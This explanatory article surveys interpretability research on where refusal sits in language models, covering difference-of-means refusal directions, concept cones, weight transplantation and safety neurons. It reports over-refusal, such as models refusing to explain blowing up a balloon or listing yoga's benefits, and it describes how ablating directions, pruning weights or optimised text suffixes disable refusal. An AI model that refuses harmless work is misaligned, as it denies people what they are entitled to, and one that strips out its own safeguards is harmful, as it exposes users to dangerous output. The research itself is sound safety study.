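# Where safety behaviour sits inside an AI model, and what that means for text, images and speech

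## What does it mean for a behaviour to sit somewhere in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers who want to release one as an assistant train it further, so that it follows instructions and declines to help with serious harm. This training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. Researchers don't yet know where in the network the change ends up, and refusal might depend on a few layers or on all of them. The answer matters for how easily the behaviour breaks and whether it survives when a request arrives as a picture or a recording instead of typed text. To study this, researchers have to read and alter a model's internal numbers while it runs, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of those have fewer than ten billion weights.

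A sentence such as "refusal sits in layer 16" can mean several things, and some of the apparent disagreement between papers probably comes from confusing these meanings. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how a model works.

### One request through the network

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs the question "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" A model should refuse the first and answer the second. Before either question reaches the network, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps them in a chat template, fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The network then looks up a starting vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. That vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

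The language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Within a layer the attention heads act first. A head weighs how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, then processes each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps for the token at position i roughly as follows, leaving out details such as normalisation:

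x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Both steps add to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the components below have added, and a researcher can remove one contribution and see what happens. The MLP expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the list back down. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one entry in that longer list, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Other papers count neurons differently, so a figure such as "0.1% of neurons" means little without the definition.

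The two questions differ only in their last word, which is followed by the template's closing tokens, and these are the same for every request. Any difference between the vectors at those closing tokens must therefore have come from the words of the question, through attention, which is why refusal researchers often measure there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the first token of the answer. If that token is "I" and the next ones complete "I'm sorry", the model has begun to refuse.

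A multimodal model adds two parts in front of the language model. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns an image or a sound clip into a series of feature vectors. An interface, often called a projector, then converts these into vectors of the kind the language model already handles. In the open vision-language model from *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, the interface joins the features of four neighbouring image patches end to end and passes them through a two-layer network. The output lies in the same space as the text embeddings of a Qwen3 language model. The language model, known as the backbone, receives the image and text vectors in a single sequence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes this layout for pairings such as a CLIP image encoder with a Llama-3.1-8B backbone.

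Speech models are built the same way. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examine five models in which a speech front end feeds a text model that had already been safety-trained. One of them, DeSTA2.5, also gives the text model a written transcript.

### What safety training adds

Training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Safety training turns it into an aligned model. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, or they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model's weights towards the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes this adjustment using a separate reward model, which direct preference optimisation does not need. The amount of data can be modest. *Localizing Safety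 Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that safety training for RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the aligned models it studies, used about 15,000 examples. Roughly 10,000 were direct harmful questions and 5,000 were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal.

The usual side effect is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on safety answers that open with a stock apology, and the resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

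Developers want more from safety training than refusal, but most studies of where safety behaviour sits measure refusal, largely for practical reasons. Chat models generally refuse harmful requests, while base models do so much less. Benchmarks supply both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The first word or two of a response usually show whether the model has refused, so researchers don't have to interpret a long answer, though this shortcut has a drawback, which the section on scoring below explains.

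### Readable here, needed here, changed here

Suppose a researcher claims that refusal "is in" layer 8 because a request's harmfulness can be read there. The researcher would test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict whether the request was harmful. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point, but not that any later layer uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, adds that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property, such as a telltale word, and that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. One control is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

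A stronger claim is that the output depends on what happens at a particular place in the model, which researchers test by intervening there. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the change in some output score F when an internal quantity takes a different value and everything before it stays the same. In ablation, the researcher removes a component or a direction during the run to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with its value from another run or with an average over many runs. Usage has not settled, and Zhang and colleagues class replacement with an average as ablation. For example, a researcher could save the vector at the last token of the house question, paste it into the same place while the model processes the balloon question, and see whether the model refuses to discuss balloons.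 If it does, that vector was sufficient to cause refusal in that run.

The two kinds of evidence can give very different results. Foo and Lee had a synthetic voice read harmful and harmless requests to Qwen2.5-Omni. The harmful and harmless clips were almost perfectly separable at every backbone layer they intervened on, including layer 8. They then removed the separating direction at one layer at a time and measured how far the model's lean towards refusal fell. It fell by 7.10 when they removed the direction at layer 16, but by only 0.10 at layer 8.

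Foo and Lee state that their test shows where the refusal score depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal, so even the large effect at layer 16 doesn't show that the model computes refusal there. Similarly, cutting the wire between a switch and a lamp turns the lamp off, although the wire only carries the current. A small effect is also ambiguous, because later or parallel components may make up for what the researcher removed, which interpretability researchers call self-repair.

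The third claim is that training changed this place. Researchers test it by comparing the aligned model with its base model. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows which weights changed, but a large change may have nothing to do with refusal. Comparing internal features can also mislead because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a feature that looks new after training may be an old one that has rotated. Weight transplantation tests the effect on behaviour. The researcher copies chosen weights from the aligned model into the base model and counts how many harmful requests the hybrid refuses.

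Zong and colleagues did this with two pairs of models: RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its original. They kept only test requests that the aligned model refused and the base model answered, up to 30 per condition in the main experiments. The two models in each pair share an architecture, so any refusals the hybrid gains must come from the copied weights. But those weights work together with the rest of the base model's weights, and a set that has no effect alone may still matter in combination with another. They say their result shows where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the model computes with it.

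### The arithmetic of a direction

Much of the work on dependence looks for a direction in the residual stream instead of a neuron or a head. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the vector at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In a residual stream with only two numbers, two harmful requests might give the vectors (5, 3) and (7, 1), with mean (6, 2). Two harmless ones might give (2, −1) and (4, −3), with mean (3, −2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

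The component of any vector x along this direction is the dot product x·r̂. For the harmful requests it comes to 5.4 and 5.0, for the harmless ones to 0.4 and 0. A cut-off at 2.7 separates them without error, so r̂ already works as a probe. To test dependence, one removes the component:

x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

The harmful vector (7, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 along the direction, so removing it gives x′ = (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). This is the vector of the second harmless request, so no later layer could tell the two requests apart from this token alone. The reverse operation adds r to a harmless vector. For example, (2, −1) + (3, 4) = (5, 3), which is the vector of the first harmful request. If removing the direction stops refusals and adding it produces them, the direction affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it. This literature calls a direction a refusal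 direction if it separates refused from accepted requests and passes such tests.

Real streams have thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate r for every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then chose the candidate that worked best on a separate validation set. They argued that one such direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models.

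The way a direction is removed affects what the experiment can show about where a behaviour sits. Arditi and colleagues erased their direction at every layer and every token, which tests whether the model depends on it anywhere. Foo and Lee fitted a direction for each layer and removed it at that layer alone, which tests where the output depends on it. They also rescaled the remaining vector to its original length, to rule out the effect being caused by a shorter vector.

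The formulas call for two cautions. First, removal sets the component to zero, which may not be where harmless requests lie. Their average component in the example is 0.2, which is close enough, but in a real model it could be far from zero, and the ablated vector would then resemble neither kind of request. Second, the difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of requests, including phrasing. Foo and Lee's harmless requests came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. It was still far larger than the effect at layer 8, so the order of the layers held, but most of the original effect at layer 16 depended on that particular pairing of prompts.

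### Scoring a refusal

Each of these tests needs a way to measure refusal. The easiest is a keyword match, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checks a widely used list of 31 such phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. For example, the model that Kim and Kim trained on explanations alone begins its reply to the house question with "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and never apologises. A keyword match can also wrongly count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies.

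A judge model, a second language model that reads the whole answer, catches more. In the same validation, a judge fine-tuned for the task agreed with the human consensus almost as closely as the two human annotators agreed with each other (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.80 against 0.81). Other judges do much worse. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 answers that a small judge, Gemma-3-4B, had labelled as refusals, and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs perform worse on another's, and that attacks can distort answers in ways that were absent from the judges' training data. This is a concern for ablation studies, because a model with a piece removed is in effect a different model and may give odd answers.

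Judges also differ in what they measure. Arditi and colleagues used keywords to score refusal and the judge model Llama Guard 2 to score safety, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful if, for example, it is gibberish. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer, so it depends on the safety score and can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%.

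A single refusal score can also hide why a model refused, and only refusals on safety grounds are relevant here. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates safety refusals from refusals made because the picture does not support an answer, and has another label for refusals that give no clear reason.

Researchers who study internals often skip the full answer and read the first output token. Foo and Lee fix a list of refusal openers (such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately") and a list of compliance openers (such as "Sure", "Here" and "To"), and with z for a token's logit they compute

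G = log Σ e^z over refusal openers − log Σ e^z over compliance openers

G is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal openers' total probability to the compliance openers' total probability. If "I" and "Sorry" have logits 6 and 4, and "Sure" and "Here" have 3 and 2, G is about 2.8, which means the refusal openers are together about 17 times as probable as the compliance openers. The fall in G of 7.10 at layer 16 divides this ratio by about 1,200, while the fall of 0.10 at layer 8 divides it by 1.1.

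In some models, the first token is a very good sign of whether the model is refusing. All 300 refusals that Foo and Lee had stored from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds much the same in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B if "As" is also counted as a refusal opening. The opening is a less reliable sign in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't". That phrase opens about 88% of the model's refusals, but its probability is higher for a randomly chosen refused request than for a randomly chosen answered one only about 76% of the time.

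The margin, G, is least reliable on outputs produced after ablation, where it drops to around zero. On 180 outputs from Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of G matched a judge's reading of the full text 81% of the time. Agreement was 97% where G was far from zero, but 70% on the outputs after ablation. A shift in the margin also does not guarantee a change in what the model writes. Similar shifts turned three quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

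### Why the place matters

Multimodal models mostly inherit their safety from the backbone, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), because unsafe multimodal training data is much harder to collect than unsafe text. An input route is the form in which a request arrives, such as typed text, an image, speech or another language, and a safeguard can protect only the routes that reach it. Every route passes through the backbone's layers, but if refusal depends on a direction, a safeguard there covers only the inputs whose vectors have a large enough component along that direction. In the two-number model, a picture of the house question might arrive as (8, −6). That vector is longer than any of the others, but its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0, so the safeguard would not cover it.

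Behaviour alone suggests that text and images trigger refusal by different routes. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports tests on ten vision-language models. Five refused openly harmful typed requests more than 90% of the time, whether the picture was harmful, blank or missing. When a harmful picture came with a harmless typed question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. The paper counts refusals in the second case as over-refusals, so the low rate is not a failure in itself, but it means that typed words influence refusal far more than pictures do in these models.

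## Is refusal carried by one direction or by several?

In the two-number example above, one direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing it made them indistinguishable. If refusal in a real model also depends on a single direction, the model is easier to make unsafe, because anything that suppresses that direction switches refusal off. If several directions can each cause refusal, the others could still do so after one is suppressed.

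### The evidence for one direction

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction is enough. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts to choose among each model's candidate directions. Adding a candidate had to make the model, on average, more likely than not to refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where removal might simply stop the model from producing words like "I". From the candidates that passed, they took the one whose removal lowered refusal most. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

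They then used new prompts to test whether the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. To test necessity, they removed it while each model answered 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these, but with the direction removed, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. To test sufficiency, they added the direction at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

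Removing an arbitrary direction does not usually have this effect. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left refusal rates in Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal varies more across models. On the validation prompts, adding it brought the average log-odds of refusal to 6.7 in Gemma 2B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, barely better than even odds.

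Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They looked for one working direction per model, so their result doesn't show how many others would also work. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### What redundancy would look like

Refusal would be fully redundant if a model had two or more separate signals, each sufficient to cause a refusal. Adding one of them to a harmless request would still produce a refusal, so the sufficiency test would pass. The necessity test would fail, because the model would keep refusing after one signal was removed. The removal results therefore count against full redundancy in these 13 models.

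However, a difference of means can combine several signals into one direction. Suppose a model's stream has only two numbers, and each axis carries a separate refusal signal. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0) and harmful ones average (4, 4), so the difference of means points diagonally, halfway between the two signals. Removing that direction from a harmful request at (4, 4) gives (0, 0), which erases both signals. But removing it from a request at (6, 2) gives (2, −2), which leaves part of the first signal. If two redundant signals always rose and fell together, this method could not distinguish them from a single signal. To find out whether there are separate signals, researchers have to search for other directions that also control refusal.

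### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a refusal direction by optimisation instead of averaging. They used gradient descent to adjust a random vector towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised vector was about as effective at making the model answer harmful requests as removing the difference of means, and it did less damage to the model's other behaviour. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 on a test of truthfulness when unaltered, 52.8 with the difference of means removed and 56.7 with the optimised vector removed.

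They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. They trained N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N, each of length 1, so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

would work as a refusal direction by itself. This set of combinations is what they call a concept cone. A one-dimensional cone is a single ray, which is the picture in Arditi and colleagues' account. A two-dimensional cone with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane between those vectors, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The weights can't be negative because adding a refusal direction backwards would push the model away from refusing.

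Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, removing each one separately and measuring the attack success rate. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones better than smaller models did, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

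Removing either of two perpendicular directions can stop refusal, even though taking b₁ out of a vector leaves its component along b₂ unchanged. That component is unchanged only at the point of removal, because later layers compute from the altered vector. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, removed one of the two and tracked the other on 128 harmful requests. Whichever direction they removed, the other also weakened in the later layers. Perpendicular directions can therefore belong to the same mechanism, so the dimension of a cone is not a count of mechanisms.

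They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, based on cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. By penalising such changes during training, they found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Removing any one of these raised the attack success rate well above the rate for removing a random vector, though later ones had weaker effects. When they removed several together in Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose as they added directions, exceeded the rate for the difference-of-means direction at four, and then rose little further.

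Refusal weakened gradually as more independent directions were removed, which suggests that several directions each contribute part of it. If refusal were fully redundant, removing directions would have had no effect until the last signal was gone. If the difference of means carried all of refusal, removing a direction independent of it would have had no effect at all.

The number of separate mechanisms is still uncertain. Gradient descent finds vectors that change the output, whether or not the model normally uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards the same example answers, which came from runs with the difference of means removed or added, and they list these shared targets as a limitation. They have some evidence that ordinary input can reach these directions. When they attached strings of text optimised to suppress the first independent direction,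 36% of harmful requests got through, about as many as when they removed the direction itself.

### Refusing for different reasons

These experiments concern harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests that are unclear or impossible. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) call all of these refusals and compare 11 kinds from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, too ambiguous to answer, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. The last comes from a test of over-refusal.

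The direction for each kind of refusal is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones, computed in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The similarity between hate speech and incomplete requests was 0.42, and between over-refusal and incomplete requests it was −0.06. Fresh samples of prompts from the same source gave similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling chance does not explain the differences, but differences in topic might.

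Adding the directions to Gemma had similar effects at full strength but not at a lower strength. On a test set where Gemma normally refuses half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts, each of the 11 directions at full strength raised both shares above 90%. The paper compares this to a single control knob, but differences between the directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the four directions for unclear or impossible requests, and 56% to 82% with the other seven. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at full strength.

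The wording of the refusals varied more. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's sampled refusals cited its limits as an AI, even though the requests were harmful. With the direction for inappropriate topics, all of them cited safety or ethics. The refusals differed less in Llama, where safety was usually the most common reason whichever direction they added.

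Removing a direction is a better test of redundancy than adding one, because addition would succeed whether or not the model had backup signals. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind ended at most 14% of refusals across a mixed test set, a result that full redundancy would also produce. But removing one direction computed from 32 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, ended 76% of refusals in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. If each refusal had an intact backup, a single direction could have done that only by combining the signals.

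The same results weaken the case that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism. Another direction from the same dataset, computed from a different selection of prompts, ended only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 13% in Qwen. The effect depends heavily on the choice of prompts, so a direction that transfers poorly may just be a poor estimate. According to the paper's summary, the broad effect comes from mixing prompts from all 11 kinds. But in Qwen, the WildGuardMix direction produced the 87% figure, while evenly mixed directions averaged 35% over five draws.

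A comparison that removes the same direction for both kinds of prompt is more convincing. Removing the successful WildGuardMix direction from Gemma ended 96% of refusals on the safety and content-policy prompts but only 25% on the unclear or impossible ones. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92% against 76%) and in Llama (65% against 53%). So, at least in Gemma, refusal of impossible requests seems to depend largely on something other than the direction that controls refusal of harmful ones.

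Joad and colleagues looked for what the 11 kinds have in common using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Gemma's dictionary had 16,384 features per layer. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rate on refused harmful prompts most exceeded their rate on answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists at each of three layers. That figure probably overstates how much the kinds share, because ten of them used the same pool of harmless prompts and a list of 1,000 may include features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. But the steering results also point to a common core. In Gemma, adding the average direction of ten top features raised refusal for every kind, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. Other features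 were specific to one kind, such as requests to transcribe audio or predict exact future events. Joad and colleagues conclude that the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely shared features.

### Controlling refusal and representing it

One direction can control refusal even if other directions also contribute to it. Suppose a model adds up contributions from three directions and refuses when the total exceeds 4.5. A harmful request contributes 3, 2 and 1, which makes 6. Removing the largest contribution leaves 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 5 along the same direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse. This direction passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency, although it supplied only half of the original total. Removing the contribution of 2 also stops the refusal, but removing the contribution of 1 does not. Other requests would exceed the threshold by different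 amounts, so removing more directions would end refusals gradually, as in Gemma 2 2B. This sum is only an illustration, but it shows how Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues can both be right about their measurements. Their results conflict only if "a single direction" means that no other direction contributes.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measure how a behaviour is controlled separately from how it is represented. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Each extra direction should strengthen control up to that number and add little beyond it. They tried sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answer also stayed coherent. For refusal of harmful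 requests, one direction was enough in both models. If several signals could each have produced refusal on their own, removal would have kept failing until the set covered all of them.

Their three statistical methods all found effective directions in Qwen, and two did in Llama, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that more than one direction can control refusal. Principal component analysis failed in Llama. It subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before looking for directions, which may have removed the most useful information.

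Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the directions that control refusal of harmful requests did little to stop these instructed refusals. They then computed new directions by comparing refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions, but even five of these did not reliably control instructed refusal. They take this as evidence that instructed refusal has a more complex geometry. However, removing the new directions from Llama also failed to stop it refusing plain harmful requests, although removing one direction is known to be enough there, so the method may have missed the relevant directions. The result with the original directions is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ.

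Even for harmful requests, one direction does not always fully control refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, blocked one direction at a single layer. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result need not contradict Wang and colleagues' result for the same model, because they removed their direction throughout the middle third of the layers. When a direction is blocked at only one layer, other layers may still supply it. In Llama, the direction also affects more than refusal, since blocking it lowered accuracy on 48 moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%.

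Many components can also write to the same direction. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson traced which parts of the network write the refusal signal at the template token just before the answer. The top attention head supplied 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution and the top ten supplied 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs accounted for 38% of everything written there.

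## Which layers, neurons and weights carry refusal?

Measuring how much each part of OLMo-3-7B adds to the refusal direction shows where the signal comes from during a run, but not which weights safety training had to change to produce it. An attention head might add much of the signal even if its own weights barely differ from the base model's, because changed weights in earlier layers give it different input. Zong and colleagues studied the weights directly by copying parts of an aligned model into its base model.

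### Moving refusal into a base model

One hybrid received the aligned model's attention weights in every layer, and another received its MLP weights in every layer. Each hybrid then answered 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. Only the aligned model refuses these prompts, so a hybrid would refuse about 30 per benchmark if the transferred weights carried all of the refusal behaviour, and about 0 if they carried none.

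| Model pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. The gap was wider in a larger check on the RealSafe pair, which used 100 new harmful prompts: 61 refusals with the MLP weights and 8 with the attention weights.

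Part of this gap may come from the number of weights copied. The MLP hybrids received far more of the aligned model, because each layer has about four MLP weights for every attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B, and about seven in the Qwen architecture behind RealSafe. In the larger check, copying both kinds of weights in the upper half of the network restored 44 refusals, although that hybrid received many fewer weights than the MLP hybrid.

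The aligned model in the Llama pair descends from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the base model is the plain version. The copied weights therefore reflect general instruction tuning as well as safety training.

Zong and colleagues copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers to see which depths mattered. In the larger check, layers 8–11 restored the most refusals, 13 out of 100, followed by layers 20–23 with 11 and layers 4–7 with 8. The remaining blocks restored between 4 and 7 each. No single block came close to the 61 refusals of the full set.

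They also ran a greedy search, which starts from the base model, adds whichever block raises refusal most, and repeats until every block has been added. They ran it once for each pair on each benchmark, and layers 8–11 came first all six times. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because both SGXSTest results depended on a tie-break that counted answers that were safe without being refusals. In the RealSafe pair, layers 8–11 had tied with four other blocks, and in the Llama pair no block had produced any refusals. Across all three benchmarks, the single-block evidence for layers 8–11 in the Llama pair is three refusals in 90 attempts.

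### Why more aligned weights can mean less refusal

Adding aligned blocks did not always increase refusals. In the RealSafe pair on TwinPrompt, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with the seventh. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, refusals fell from 8 to 4 when layers 20–23 were added. Five of the six searches had at least one drop in refusals.

A block can lower refusal in a hybrid because safety training adjusted it to work with other weights that the hybrid lacks. Suppose a model refuses when some score passes 2.5. In the aligned model, an early MLP block adds 3 for a harmful request, a later MLP block subtracts 1 to limit over-refusal, and the attention layers add 2. The total is 4, so the model refuses. A hybrid with only the early block scores 3 and also refuses. With the later block as well, it scores 2 and answers because it lacks the attention weights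 that offset the subtraction. Zong and colleagues did not trace the cause of the drop, but they found that the block responsible differed between benchmarks, as one would expect if each block's effect depends on the other weights present.

Some of the drops may be chance, because the models sampled their answers at random. Three RealSafe hybrids received all seven blocks in different orders and ended up as the same model, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts. A greedy search also tends to keep candidates that scored well by chance. In the larger check, refusals fell only from 64 to 61. A finer experiment gives somewhat better evidence of interference. Copying the MLP weights of layers 8 and 9 together restored fewer refusals than copying those of layer 8 alone on all three benchmarks, with totals of 7 and 14.

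The MLP weights also transferred wrongful refusals. In the larger check on the RealSafe pair, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts and the attention hybrid refused 2. These prompts had passed a filter like the one for harmful prompts, which selected cases relevant to over-refusal. The MLP hybrid therefore seems to have inherited about a third of the aligned model's errors, along with 61% of its correct refusals. It would not refuse a third of ordinary harmless requests. In the Llama pair, the MLP hybrid wrongly refused none of 5 harmless prompts on TwinPrompt and 3 of 18 on SGXSTest, but these samples are too small to compare the two pairs.

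### How many weights does refusal need?

Zong and colleagues moved whole matrices, so their experiment can't show how many of the weights inside them matter, but other researchers have tried to count the weights that do.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights in Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat that matter for refusal but not for much else. They scored each weight w by

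importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L measures how improbable the model finds a given answer. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, for example. They averaged these scores over a set of refusals, and separately over answers to ordinary instructions.

The weights that scored highest on refusals also mattered for general tasks. Removing them from the 7B model ended refusal but cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining high-scoring weights, less than 3% of all weights in the model, raised the attack success rate close to 100% and kept accuracy above 50%. They counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked stock refusal phrases, so the result is better evidence that the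 model stopped refusing than that its answers were harmful.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted MLP neurons, which are the entries in the longer list of numbers inside each MLP. They gave Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b ordinary instruction training, then safety training. They ran the models from before and after the safety training on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed.

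Researchers tested whether the top-ranked neurons cause safe behaviour by replacing their activations in the less safe model with those from the safety-trained model at every token as it wrote an answer. Replacing about 20,000 neurons was enough to recover more than 90% of the effect of safety training. That is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Replacing random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. A separate model scored how unsafe each answer was, with lower numbers for safer answers. On one set of test questions, the replacement lowered Llama-2's average score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained model's −11.8. On the harder HarmBench prompts, the average with the replacement was −8.0, compared with −11.0 for the safety-trained model.

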